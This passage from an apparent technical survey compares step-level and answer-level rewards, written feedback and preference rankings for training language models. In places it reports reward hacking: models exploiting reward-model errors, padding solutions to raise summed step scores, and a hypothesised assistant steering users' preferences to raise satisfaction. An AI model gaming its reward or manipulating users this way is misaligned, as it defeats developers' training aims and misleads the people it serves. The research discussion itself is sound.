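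Six months later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI reported that step labels worked clearly better than answer labels. They used MATH, a collection of harder, competition-style problems, and models built on GPT-4. People marked each step as positive, negative or, if ambiguous, neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

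The researchers mostly showed people wrong solutions that their current process reward model rated highly, so that people wouldn't spend time on obvious errors. In a smaller simulation, they estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a random solution.

In the main test in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, each reward model chose from 1,860 solutions per problem. The process reward model picked a right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority vote. On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the process reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model scored 63.8%.

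The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They used their large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions. Models trained on step labels did better than those trained on answer labels at every dataset size. Some of the advantage came from solutions like B, which reach the right answer through wrong steps. The large model rejected such solutions, so the gap was narrower when it supplied the answer labels too.

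#### Why the gains differ

The main difference is probably the amount of feedback, since PRM800K has about 80 times as many step labels as the earlier study. Lightman and colleagues found that a small number of step labels gave similar results to a large number of answer labels, which fits the earlier finding. As the number of step labels grew, they gave better results than answer labels.

Problem difficulty matters too, because locating the first error adds more information on hard problems with long solutions than on easy problems with short ones. Suppose nine out of ten attempts are wrong, and the first error is equally likely to fall on any of ten steps. A label for the answer alone then provides 0.47 bits of information, while a label that also identifies the first wrong step provides about 3.5 bits.

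The studies also differ in what they tried to change. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so their 78.2% shows that step labels make a better selector of solutions, but not that the model writing those solutions reasons any better.

### Why developers turned to checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes reinforcement learning without step labels. A program rewarded the model for mathematical answers that matched the known ones, code that passed test cases, and output in the required format. During training, the first version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

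For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. Leaving the format reward aside, a right answer has a reward r of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the training signal for a solution is

A = (r − average reward in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four of the 16 answers are right, each right solution gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every step in a solution gets the same signal, so training reinforces the slips in solution B along with the rest of its steps. But over many attempts, good steps appear more often in successful solutions than bad steps do, so training uses computing power to locate the errors.

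*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for dropping process reward models:

1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to judge whether a step is right. Labels from models may be poor, and labels from people don't scale.
3. A model in training learns to exploit a process reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model to keep up is expensive.

DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, and cautioned that its own failure did not prove the method unworkable. The third objection also applies to outcome reward models, which DeepSeek likewise avoided for reasoning tasks. It used learned rewards for general qualities such as helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked the same exploitation. Whether the reward comes from a reliable check or a learned judge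 therefore matters more than whether it scores answers or steps.

Rewarding only answers left R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English with Chinese. A reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but the model slightly less accurate.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) points out that a model rewarded only for answers can also learn shortcuts unrelated to correct reasoning, such as memorised patterns. But the paper warns that step rewards can make reasoning needlessly long unless developers combine them with constraints on the whole solution.

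### Step labels made by models

Because human marking is slow, most developers of process reward models now get their labels from other models. In one common method, a model is given a solution up to a certain step and finishes it several times, and the developers count how many continuations reach the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used eight continuations and labelled a step correct if at least one reached the right answer.

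This measures whether the model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is right. If one continuation corrects the error in "144 − 30 = 124" and reaches 50, the wrong step gets a good label. On a hard problem, all eight continuations may fail after a correct step, which then gets a bad label.

Zhang and colleagues, from the team behind the Qwen models, compared three sources of labels using two tests. In the first, the reward model chose among eight solutions. The second was ProcessBench, a benchmark in which experts have marked the first wrong step in each solution or found none. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the first wrong step and the share of correct solutions in which it flags nothing, so a model that never flags anything scores 0.

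| Source of step labels | Training examples | Right answers, best of eight | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were clearly the best for locating errors, even though there were fewer of them and they covered only MATH problems. They came last for choosing answers, but the differences there were small and none of the three beat a majority vote (66.2%).

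A comparison of two larger Qwen reward models shows the same pattern. The outcome reward model chose right answers 68.9% of the time and the process reward model 69.3%, but they scored 38.9 and 78.3 on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds mistakes in reasoning. The process reward model would therefore mainly help developers who want to find mistakes, not just pick answers.

That process reward model was trained without human step labels. Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions for which the continuations and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was. In a test, this filter kept about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on that subset located errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

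Models still have difficulty finding wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. The larger Qwen model found the error in 58% of such cases on average, and a smaller one trained on PRM800K in 38%. Several other public models found it in less than 30%. Four of these also gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they had largely come to judge the answer instead of the steps.

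Models can also learn to judge steps without step labels. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when Zhang and colleagues asked it to find the error. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Is PRM Necessary?* that reinforcement learning on problem solving alone also develops the ability to judge steps.

More recent methods try to derive step labels from answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution, and rewards only the overall verdict. *SPRM* (2026) estimates how much each step contributed to the result. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) instead uses how confidently a teacher model routes text among its specialised subnetworks.

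Explicit step labels are still useful, though. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces another alternative to them, but finds that a Qwen process reward model trained on large-scale step labels still does best overall on ProcessBench.

### Where step labels still help

Step labels are most useful when no program can check the result. A proof written in ordinary language has no final number to compare, and its argument can be invalid even if its conclusion is true. DeepSeek therefore returned to judging reasoning in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). It trained one model to find problems in proofs and added a second check on whether those problems were real. It rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing faults in its own proofs. DeepSeek later labelled harder proofs without human annotators by using more computing power to verify them. These judgements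 can include written criticism as well as marks.

In principle, step labels also have an advantage on long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, about 0.5% of its attempts succeed. In 92% of groups of 16 attempts, every attempt would fail, so all the rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from them. A judge who marks the first error would still provide information about each attempt. *GPRM* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether models can find the earliest critical error in records of AI agents at work, including agents shopping on a simulated website.

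But long tasks also make steps harder to judge. *InftyThink+* (2026), a method for very long reasoning, gives one reward to the whole attempt because step labels are often noisy and hard to define at that length.

Errors that cancel out matter most when people will read or reuse the reasoning. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses 12 masks in two days, but wrote in an intermediate step that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". Checking only the final answer would accept this solution, although the wording of that step would confuse a pupil.

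Sound steps can also make it easier to predict when a system is likely to be wrong. When Uesato and colleagues let the system with the process reward model decline the 30% of problems it was least sure of, its error rate fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction, compared with about threefold for the model trained only on final answers.

They also argue, without testing this, that an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction might learn to steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judged each action on its own merits, later changes in their preferences would not raise the reward for the action that caused them.

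### Why step rewards are hard to use

Researchers often use line breaks to define a step. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line, and Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines. Neither rule suits a model that tries an idea, notices a mistake and goes back. Marking the abandoned idea as wrong might discourage useful exploration, but ignoring it might leave a real error unpenalized.

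The way a program combines the scores can also create bad incentives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the process reward as the sum of the step scores. If every step scores 0.95, four steps earn 3.8 and ten earn 9.5, so the model can gain by padding its solution with safe remarks. Multiplying the scores instead gives 0.81 for four steps and 0.60 for ten, which rewards the model for leaving steps out. Lightman and colleagues saw a version of the padding problem while collecting labels, when some solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress.

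One remedy is to make the reward for steps depend on the answer. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a method called Posterior GRPO rewards good reasoning about code only if the finished program is correct, so plausible steps alone aren't rewarded. But this requires an answer that can be checked, and step labels would help most on tasks where it can't be. Rewarding good written steps also doesn't guarantee that those steps produced the answer.

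Finally, people who can mark steps reliably are scarce, and even good annotators disagree. Lightman and colleagues accepted only labellers whose marks matched the researchers' own on at least 75% of 30 test questions. For one of Uesato and colleagues' systems, 2.1% of right answers contained a wrong step if two annotators both had to see an error, and 22.8% did if one was enough. These were grade-school problems, and far fewer people could mark a research-level proof.

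## Do written comments on a model's reasoning change what it does?

A step label can mark the line "144 − 30 = 124" as wrong, and a written comment can add that the result should be 114 and that the later steps need redoing. Such comments often change the model's reasoning but less often fix its answer. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that the improvement disappears once the comment is no longer in the model's input. To make it last, developers have to store the comment or train the model on it.

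Comments therefore have three uses, and all three appear in the earlier work surveyed in *More Than a Score* (2026), a paper on training recommender systems with written feedback.

| Use | What happens to the comment | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The model reads it and tries again | The current answer |
| Memory | A program stores it and adds it to the input when a similar case comes up | Answers to cases the program recognises as similar |
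| Training | Developers use it to adjust the model's weights | Any later answer |

In many of the experiments, another model wrote the comments, often with access to the correct answer. The results therefore show what good comments can do, and may not hold for comments written by users.

### Repairing the current answer

Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *What if you said that differently?*, followed people's comments all the way to the new answer. Their procedure had four steps:

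1. A language model, GPT-3.5, reads a passage and a question and writes a rationale.
2. The same model answers the question from the rationale alone, without the passage.
3. A person who knows that the answer is wrong writes where the error is, what kind of error it is, what exactly is wrong and how to repair it, without giving away the right answer.
4. The model rewrites the rationale using the comment, then answers again from the new version.

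The second step ensures that the answer depends on the rationale.

The researchers used two sets of questions. Quoref tests whether a reader can work out who or what a passage refers to, and PubMedQA asks about medical research. Health care workers commented on the medical questions. Each question received five comments, one for each rationale format, for a total of 490 comments on 98 Quoref questions and 555 on 111 PubMedQA questions. Each comment took roughly six to eight minutes to write. The table shows how often the new rationale incorporated the comment and how often the new answer was right.

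| Format of the rationale | Quoref: carried out | Quoref: answer fixed | PubMedQA: carried out | PubMedQA: answer fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted sentences, with pronouns explained | 50.0% | 29.7% | 71.0% | 15.0% |
| Quoted phrases, each with an inference | 51.7% | 38.3% | 63.0% | 20.4% |
| Plan made of fixed operations | 57.9% | 38.6% | 55.8% | 8.7% |
| Smaller questions and their answers | 49.2% | 36.5% | 59.0% | 14.3% |
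| Tree of yes/no questions | 56.3% | 37.5% | 69.5% | 17.1% |

People found the quoted sentences easiest to comment on, perhaps because it is easy to say that something is missing, but this format led to the fewest corrected answers on Quoref. The plan made from a set list of operations led to the most corrected answers on Quoref and the fewest on PubMedQA. For example, one medical question was whether a lack of vitamin D is related to a joint disorder, and the commenter objected that the study had no control group. That objection is easy to include in a free-text inference, but hard to include in a plan that can only extract sentences, identify something or answer a smaller question.

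The differences between formats on Quoref are small. Malaviya and colleagues excluded comments that gave away the answer, and the percentages are consistent with about 60 remaining comments per format, so the best four formats differ by only a couple of answers. The rates are low partly because the researchers used only questions that the model had got wrong in all five formats. Even so, the PubMedQA result is poor. The possible answers there are yes, no and maybe, so replacing each wrong answer with one of the other two at random would fix about half of them. The model did worse than that, so it must usually have kept its original answer.

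The experiment also doesn't show how many answers the model would have fixed without a comment. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise responses from 1,000 real conversations, once with the user's remark and once without it. In each remark, the user had criticised the response or asked for a better one.

| Model that revised the response | Problem fixed without the remark | Problem fixed with it |
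|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The remark therefore added 19 points for the stronger model and 27 for the weaker one. These figures are approximate because a third model judged whether each revision had solved the problem, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, in a second test that used deliberately planted errors and comments written by a model. In that test, comments raised the repair rate from 86% to 96% for the stronger model and from 43% to 78% for the weaker one. Many of the real remarks were about the whole response, not specifically its reasoning.

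Developers who rely on a language model to judge revisions could wrongly conclude that users' comments make no difference or even do harm. In the same experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked out the real conversations in which only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem, then asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the fixed one in 34% of the cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

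#### When the comment is good and the answer stays wrong

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested how much of a good comment a model can use. A model attempted a problem, received feedback if it was wrong, and tried again up to ten times. No users took part. The feedback came in three levels:

1. A message that the answer was wrong.
2. An analysis of the error by the same model, which had been given the correct answer and, where available, a full solution.
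3. The same kind of analysis by another model, GPT-4.1 mini.

A filter masked the final answer in any analysis that contained it. More informative feedback helped, especially on hard problems. With the third level of feedback instead of the first, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose from about 47% to 73% on AIME mathematics problems and from about 86% to 97% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

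Jiang and colleagues also estimated a target for each model, the accuracy it would reach if it used all the sound feedback it had received. The best models remained 15–25% below their targets on AIME and 3–8% below on GPQA. Another model classified why two versions of Claude 3.7 still hadn't solved some problems after ten attempts. It attributed 63–100% of these failures, depending on the test, to not using clear and accurate feedback. Human checkers agreed with its classifications 96% of the time.

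GPQA questions are multiple choice with four options, so three rejections leave only one, yet models often went back to an option that had already been rejected. Making a model generate 25 answers and discarding those it had already tried improved the results but did not close the gap. The researchers found no link between these failures and the model's confidence, the number of reasoning steps or how well known the subject was. Different models also kept failing on different questions.

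*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) identifies one possible cause in small models that act as agents. When a failed tool call and its error message stayed in the input, all six models became more likely to write the same call again. Before the failure, their most likely output never matched the failed call, but afterwards it was an exact copy in 19% of cases. Nearly all of the effect came from the call's text rather than the error message. Faulty reasoning left in the input could have a similar effect, although a short command is easier to copy than an argument.

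Longer comments can also do harm. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), one agent did slightly better with detailed feedback written by a language model than with a standard warning, but no better than when left alone. The detailed feedback made another agent substantially worse. Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Let Me Teach You*, cite a 1996 review in which feedback also lowered people's performance in 38% of the cases analysed. They draw on education research to argue that useful feedback identifies the goal, compares current performance with it and gives a way to close the gap, but a comment such as "This step is wrong" does only part of this.

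### Storing comments for similar cases

A program can store a user's comment and add it to the model's input when the comment is relevant, without changing the model. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) is an early example built around GPT-3. If a user asks for a word similar to "good" and gets "wood", the user can comment on the mistake, and the program can add that comment to the input when it is relevant to a later question.

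1. Along with its answer, the model states how it understood the question, in this case as a request for a word that sounds the same.
2. The user writes that "similar to" means "with a similar meaning".
3. The program stores the question together with the comment.
4. When someone asks for a word similar to "surprised", the program finds the earlier question and adds its comment to the input.

A user can spot a model's misunderstanding without knowing the right answer. Madaan and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users, whose comments came from the datasets' labels.

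| Task | No memory | With stored comments |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about words, such as synonyms and opposites | 37% | 98% |
| Moral judgements, with a category as the comment | 48.3% | 60.0% |
| Moral judgements, with a free-text comment | 34.4% | 45.2% |

The word task has only five kinds of question, so one comment can help with many later cases. Moral situations are harder to match to earlier comments. Filling in a false time sheet and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party both involve lying to authority, but the descriptions have almost no words in common. A standard text-similarity search reached only 38.5% on the free-text task. Reaching 45.2% required a second model that generated a likely version of the relevant comment and then searched for similar ones.

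Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022), in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, tested a similar memory with real people. Their system, TeachMe, supports each answer with a short chain of statements that it rates as true. In one example, it answers that a magnet can attract a penny because a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that pennies are made of copper, then that magnets do not attract copper, and TeachMe stores both facts. For a later question about a copper pan, it retrieves up to five stored facts that share words with the question. It tries to build an argument from each one and chooses the answer with the highest-scoring argument.

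Eight of the researchers' colleagues corrected TeachMe on five questions, making 2.7 corrections per question on average. Its accuracy on 26 other questions rose from 38% to 55%. Out of 208 answers, 41 changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. The corrections did carry over to new questions, but the conditions were favourable because the new questions relied on the same five facts as the old ones and the researchers had picked a set that was difficult for TeachMe. About a fifth of the newly correct answers were based on bad arguments. In a larger test with simulated users, accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.0%.

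Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 of the larger test's questions on which the memory had not helped. In 54% of them, the right fact was in the memory but the search missed it, and in 24% the fact wasn't there. In the other 22%, the system had the fact but built a poor argument or chose a wrong one. True facts could also make an answer worse. When asked which animal breathes with gills, TeachMe changed its answer from salmon to penguins after it was given the stored statement that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns.

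Irrelevant memories are still a problem for stronger models. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of experience on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, in mathematics, coding and science. None of the feedback came from users.

| What the model could draw on | Average score |
|---|---|
| Solved examples from other problems | 62.1% |
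| Notes on strategy from other problems (two methods) | 62.7% and 64.0% |
| No feedback | 66.8% |
| Its own feedback on its earlier attempts at the same problem | 71.0% |
| The best feedback signal on those attempts | 79.3% |

Material from other problems led to worse results than no feedback. This material came from the models' own work, not from user corrections, so the result does not contradict TeachMe's. Still, a developer who adds a memory should check that the model does better with it than with an empty one.

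Outside coding, models scored 62.5% without feedback and 67.1% with their own feedback, which could be wrong. They scored 75.1% when a reliable checker told them only whether each attempt was right. Tu and colleagues treat the checker result as an upper limit, since real users rarely have such a checker.

### Training on comments

The simplest way to train on comments is to have a model carry them out and then imitate the results. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, did this for summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts:

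1. A version of GPT-3 writes a summary.
2. A person describes its most important shortcoming.
3. The model writes five revisions based on the comment.
4. A language model picks the revision that seems to carry out the comment best.
5. The developers train GPT-3 to produce that revision directly from the post, without the comment.

People wrote these comments, but about summaries rather than reasoning. Crowdworkers checked whether each revision addressed the comment's main point. Revisions the program picked at random did so 49.6% of the time, and those it picked as the best of five did so 57.4% of the time. Revisions made without any comment addressed the same point 30.8% of the time, so the comments account for only part of the improvement.

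Human judges preferred summaries from the model trained on comments to human-written ones in 31.3% of cases, compared with 28.9% for a model trained on human summaries and 27.3% for one trained on the original, uncorrected summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the advantage is modest. The main comparison also omits a model trained on revisions made without comments, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the comments. Scheurer and colleagues also tested a simpler kind of feedback, training a reward model on people's choices between two summaries. Using it to pick the best of 64 summaries beat every model trained by imitation. When they applied the same selection to the model trained on comments, judges preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 50.8% of cases, so the two kinds of feedback seem to provide partly different information.

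#### Comments and rewards together

Since 2025, researchers have combined written feedback with reinforcement learning. The obvious approach is to reward the model for a good second attempt after it reads a comment, but this may only teach it to revise well, when users want a good first answer. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of improving the first answer.

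One is to train the model to give the revised answer without seeing the comment. The training signal for each revision is

A = reward of the revision − average reward of the first attempts

If one of four first attempts is right, their average reward is 0.25, so a right revision gets a signal of 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. Subtracting the revisions' average reward instead would work badly, because every signal would be zero whenever the comments made all four revisions right.

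The other way is to train the model to predict the comment on its own attempt, in addition to training it on the usual rewards. This gives it practice in recognising its mistakes and lets it learn even from failed attempts.

The table shows how often each model's first answer was right after training. The second column is for a model that learned from rewards alone, and the third is for one that learned to revise after reading comments.

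| Task | Rewards only | Rewards, with comments in the input | Imitating revisions | Predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH problems | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

Just including comments in the input made a difference on only one of these tasks. Training on them roughly doubled accuracy on two kinds of puzzle but added only two to four points on the mathematics problems. Song and colleagues also tested Feedback Descent, a method that uses comments to improve text without changing the model's weights. It did well on story writing but reached only 5.5% on the liar puzzles, about the same as the untrained model.

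The comments came from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, while the model in training had 8 billion, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge of how to solve the puzzles. Replacing the comments with "your previous answer was incorrect" (or "correct") removed much of the benefit, which shows that their content mattered. But an ordinary user might not write comments as useful as the large model's.

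Comments seem most valuable on problems where rewards give the model nothing to learn from. In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a model already trained with reinforcement learning failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions. Telling it that its solution was wrong led to a correct revision on 7% of those questions, and adding the right answer didn't raise that figure. A step-by-step critique written by a model raised it to 55%. During training with their method, the model revises its answers only when every first attempt has failed, and then learns from both the attempts and the revisions. For one Qwen model, this raised average accuracy on eight tests by about 4.5 points compared with training on rewards alone.

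#### Learning from what users write next

Users rarely write formal critiques, but they often say what was wrong in their next message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on about 14,000 real conversations without asking anyone for labels or scores. Their method goes through a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and asks how likely the model would have been to write it if it had already seen the user's next message:

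signal = log(probability with the next message ÷ probability without it)

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains that they wanted only yes or no. If the complaint lowers the probability of the extra words from 60% to 10%, those words get a signal of −1.8, and training makes them less likely. A word whose probability doubles gets +0.7. The complaint thus affects individual words, although the user never marked any of them.

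Qwen3-8B improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five scores that Kleine Buening and colleagues report. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model responds to instructions, but lost 1.2 points on difficult prompts that include mathematics and coding. The researchers compared each model with its own untrained version, so the results do not show whether a simple score from the same users would have worked as well.

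With this method, a model can learn only what it understands when it reads the comment. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies the same idea mainly to feedback from running code, reports that larger models gain more and that weaker models can end up worse than if they were trained on rewards alone.

Training on a comment also requires deciding how widely it should apply. "The sticker has nothing to do with the diagnosis" holds for every skin photograph, but "make this shorter" may apply to only one reply. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* notes that a single message can call for several changes, each suited to different situations, or give no sound reason for a lasting change. Users can specify the scope by writing a standing rule, but for most comments the training program has to infer it.

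### Where the information is lost

Written feedback can be faulty or unclear. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, such feedback accounted for up to 31% of the problems that remained unsolved, even though the model writing it had the right answer. Real users' remarks may also be too specific to one person to train on. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered users' remarks with a language model, it classified only 48% as applying to everyone who asked the same question. For example, a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe is clear, but a model shouldn't learn from it to make every pasta recipe vegan.

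Malaviya and colleagues' figures let us separate the two later losses. On Quoref, the model failed to carry out 42–51% of the comments. Of the comments it did carry out, at most 59–74% led to the right answer, and that assumes every fixed answer came from one of them. On PubMedQA, the model carried out more comments, but at most 16–32% of those led to the right answer. Most of the loss there came after the model had revised its reasoning as the person asked.

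This could happen because the comment repaired one fault and left another, or because the model drew the wrong conclusion from a sound rationale. Developers can tell these two causes apart by giving the model a rationale that an expert has checked. If it still answers wrongly, better comments won't help, and the step from rationale to answer needs improving.

The same losses affect training. Scheurer and colleagues selected revisions that seemed to carry out the comment, so a revision could follow the comment and still teach the model a mistake. Song and colleagues' method scores the revised answer itself, which guards against this but requires a way to tell whether the answer is good.

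## What can a model learn from rankings of explanations?

Users who can't explain what is wrong with an explanation may still be able to tell which of two is better. Their rankings can teach a model which explanations people like to see. The rankings may also change how the model reaches its answers, depending on what the users ranked.

| What the user ranks | Example | What the ranking can train |
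|---|---|---|
| Explanations of one fixed answer | For the same diagnosis, prefers a highlight on the lesion to one on the patch | The part of the system that produces explanations |
| Pieces of evidence within an explanation | Puts the lesion's outline above the patch | The classifier, through an explanation loss |
| Answers shown with their explanations | Prefers "malignant, because the outline is uneven" to "benign, because there is a patch" | The model that writes both |

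Ranking explanations of a fixed answer may leave the classifier unchanged. If a separate tool draws the highlights, users' choices can train that tool to highlight the lesion while the classifier still relies on the patch. Users then see a more reassuring explanation, but the classifier has the same fault. *RewardExplainer* (2026) deliberately keeps the two separate, training one model to explain in words why a second, already trained model scored one response above another. Preferences between explanations update only the explainer, and they come from automated tests instead of users.

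When one language model writes both the reasoning and the answer, training it on either changes the weights it uses for both. Two papers use a program to rank the model's reasoning. *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (2024) pairs high-reward rationales with lower-reward ones and trains the model on the pairs to improve its reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) samples several pieces of reasoning for each input, scores them on a measure of faithfulness, and prefers the highest-scoring one over the lowest.

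Training can use a ranking of evidence directly by penalising the model when it ranks the evidence differently, as HINT does with regions of a photograph. But it is far more common to rank whole responses, which is how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts. Developers train a reward model to predict people's choices, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. People choose between responses that combine an answer with an explanation, so each choice may reflect either or both.

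There is little direct evidence on whether people's rankings of explanations improve a model's answers. Most of the evidence below comes from related cases, such as yes-or-no judgements of explanations, simulated users and choices between whole responses.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out. It assumes that every option i has a hidden score r_i, and that the probability of a person preferring i to j is

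P(i over j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

This is the formula for reward-rational choice with two options and β = 1.

Suppose users compare three highlights for the same diagnosis. They prefer the lesion to a dark corner of the photograph 80% of the time, and the dark corner to the patch 60% of the time. The first result implies a difference in scores of ln(80 ÷ 20) = 1.39, and the second a difference of ln(60 ÷ 40) = 0.41. If the patch has a score of 0, the corner has 0.41 and the lesion 1.79. The model can now predict that users will prefer the lesion to the patch 86% of the time, even though nobody has compared those two.

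Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible. Each choice adds the negative logarithm of its predicted probability to the loss. Choosing the lesion over the patch adds 0.15. Choosing the patch adds 1.95, and training on that choice moves the two scores closer together.

### What a choice leaves out

Adding 10 to all three scores changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an explanation is good. In the example, the dark corner scores higher than the patch although both are shortcuts, and a user who saw only those two would have had to reward one of them. Allowing ties doesn't help much, because a tie can mean that both explanations are good or that both are bad. The user needs a way to reject both, which is a different kind of judgement from a ranking. Because the scores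 have no zero point, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that developers test a reward model on comparisons it has not seen, and on what happens when they train with it, instead of reading its scores as absolute quality.

A choice also doesn't show why the user made it. The user may have picked the highlight on the lesion for its location, or because it was smaller or had neater edges. More comparisons can separate these reasons only if some highlights are small and neat but in the wrong place.

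The formula also assumes that people's preferences fit a single ranking. Users might prefer explanation A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is shorter, and C to A because it has more detail. If each preference holds 70% of the time, the best fit gives all three explanations the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. A survey of types of human feedback by Metz and colleagues calls pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback, though it is so common that many people treat it as the definition of RLHF.

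### Judging the reasons for a recommendation

Recommender systems are a better test of whether feedback on explanations changes behaviour, because the same users can rate the system's next recommendations. *ELIXIR* (Ghazimatin, Saha Roy and colleagues, 2021) studied explanations that consist of items the user already liked. For example, a system recommends *Fight Club* to a user because she liked *The Prestige*, which also has a surprise ending, and *Pulp Fiction*, which is also violent. If she enjoys surprise endings but hates violence, a dislike of *Fight Club* would give the system little information about the reason.

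ELIXIR therefore pairs the recommended film with each film that explains it, and asks the user whether she likes or dislikes what the two have in common. The paper calls this pairwise learning, but the user doesn't rank one explanation against another; she gives a yes or no about one reason at a time. She doesn't have to name the shared property, and the system doesn't need a feature for it, such as "violence".

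The system turns the judgements into new recommendations in four steps:

1. It represents every film as a list of 20 numbers, computed from the tags that people have given it, and measures the similarity of two films by the angle between their lists (the cosine).
2. It spreads each judgement to similar pairs of films, since a user can judge only a tiny share of all pairs.
3. It finds one list of numbers, w, for this user. Adding w to every film should make the films in liked pairs more similar and those in disliked pairs less similar.
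4. It recommends films by following links from the user to films she liked and from those to similar films, using the adjusted similarities.

Suppose two numbers describe each film, the first for surprise endings and the second for violence. *Fight Club* is (1, 1), *The Prestige* is (1, 0) and *Pulp Fiction* is (0, 1), so *Fight Club* has a similarity of 0.71 to each of the others. If w is (0, −0.5) and is added to every film's numbers, the similarity of *Fight Club* to *Pulp Fiction* falls to 0.45, but its similarity to *The Prestige* falls only to 0.60. Violence now counts for less in every recommendation this user gets. The feedback affects later recommendations because the recommender computes them from the similarities that the user is judging.

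Twenty-five computer science students each named 50 films they liked, rated 30 recommendations, and judged five films given as explanations for each recommendation. They did the same for books. They later rated the new recommendations without having to judge explanations. The table shows how many of the system's top five they liked.

| Feedback the system learned from | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|
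| Ratings of the 30 recommendations | 36.8% | 33.6% |
| 30 judgements of explanations, one for each recommendation | 59.2% | 52.8% |
| 150 judgements of explanations, five for each recommendation | 51.2% | 60.0% |

These are large gains from real users, and the second row uses no more judgements than the first. But the comparison favours explanations in two ways. This type of recommender cannot use a dislike of a single item, so it discards part of the feedback in the first row. Ghazimatin and colleagues also set the recommender to follow links between similar items 90% of the time to bring out the effect of similarity, which the judgements of pairs adjust.

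It is also unclear how much the explanations contributed. As a control, the students judged pairs that matched the recommended film with the films in their history least like it. Learning from those pairs gave 50.4% for films, almost the same as the 51.2% from five real explanations. The gap was wider when the system also used ratings of single films, with 54.4% for explanations and 48.8% for the unrelated films. Much of the benefit may come from asking about what two films share, whether or not one explains the other.

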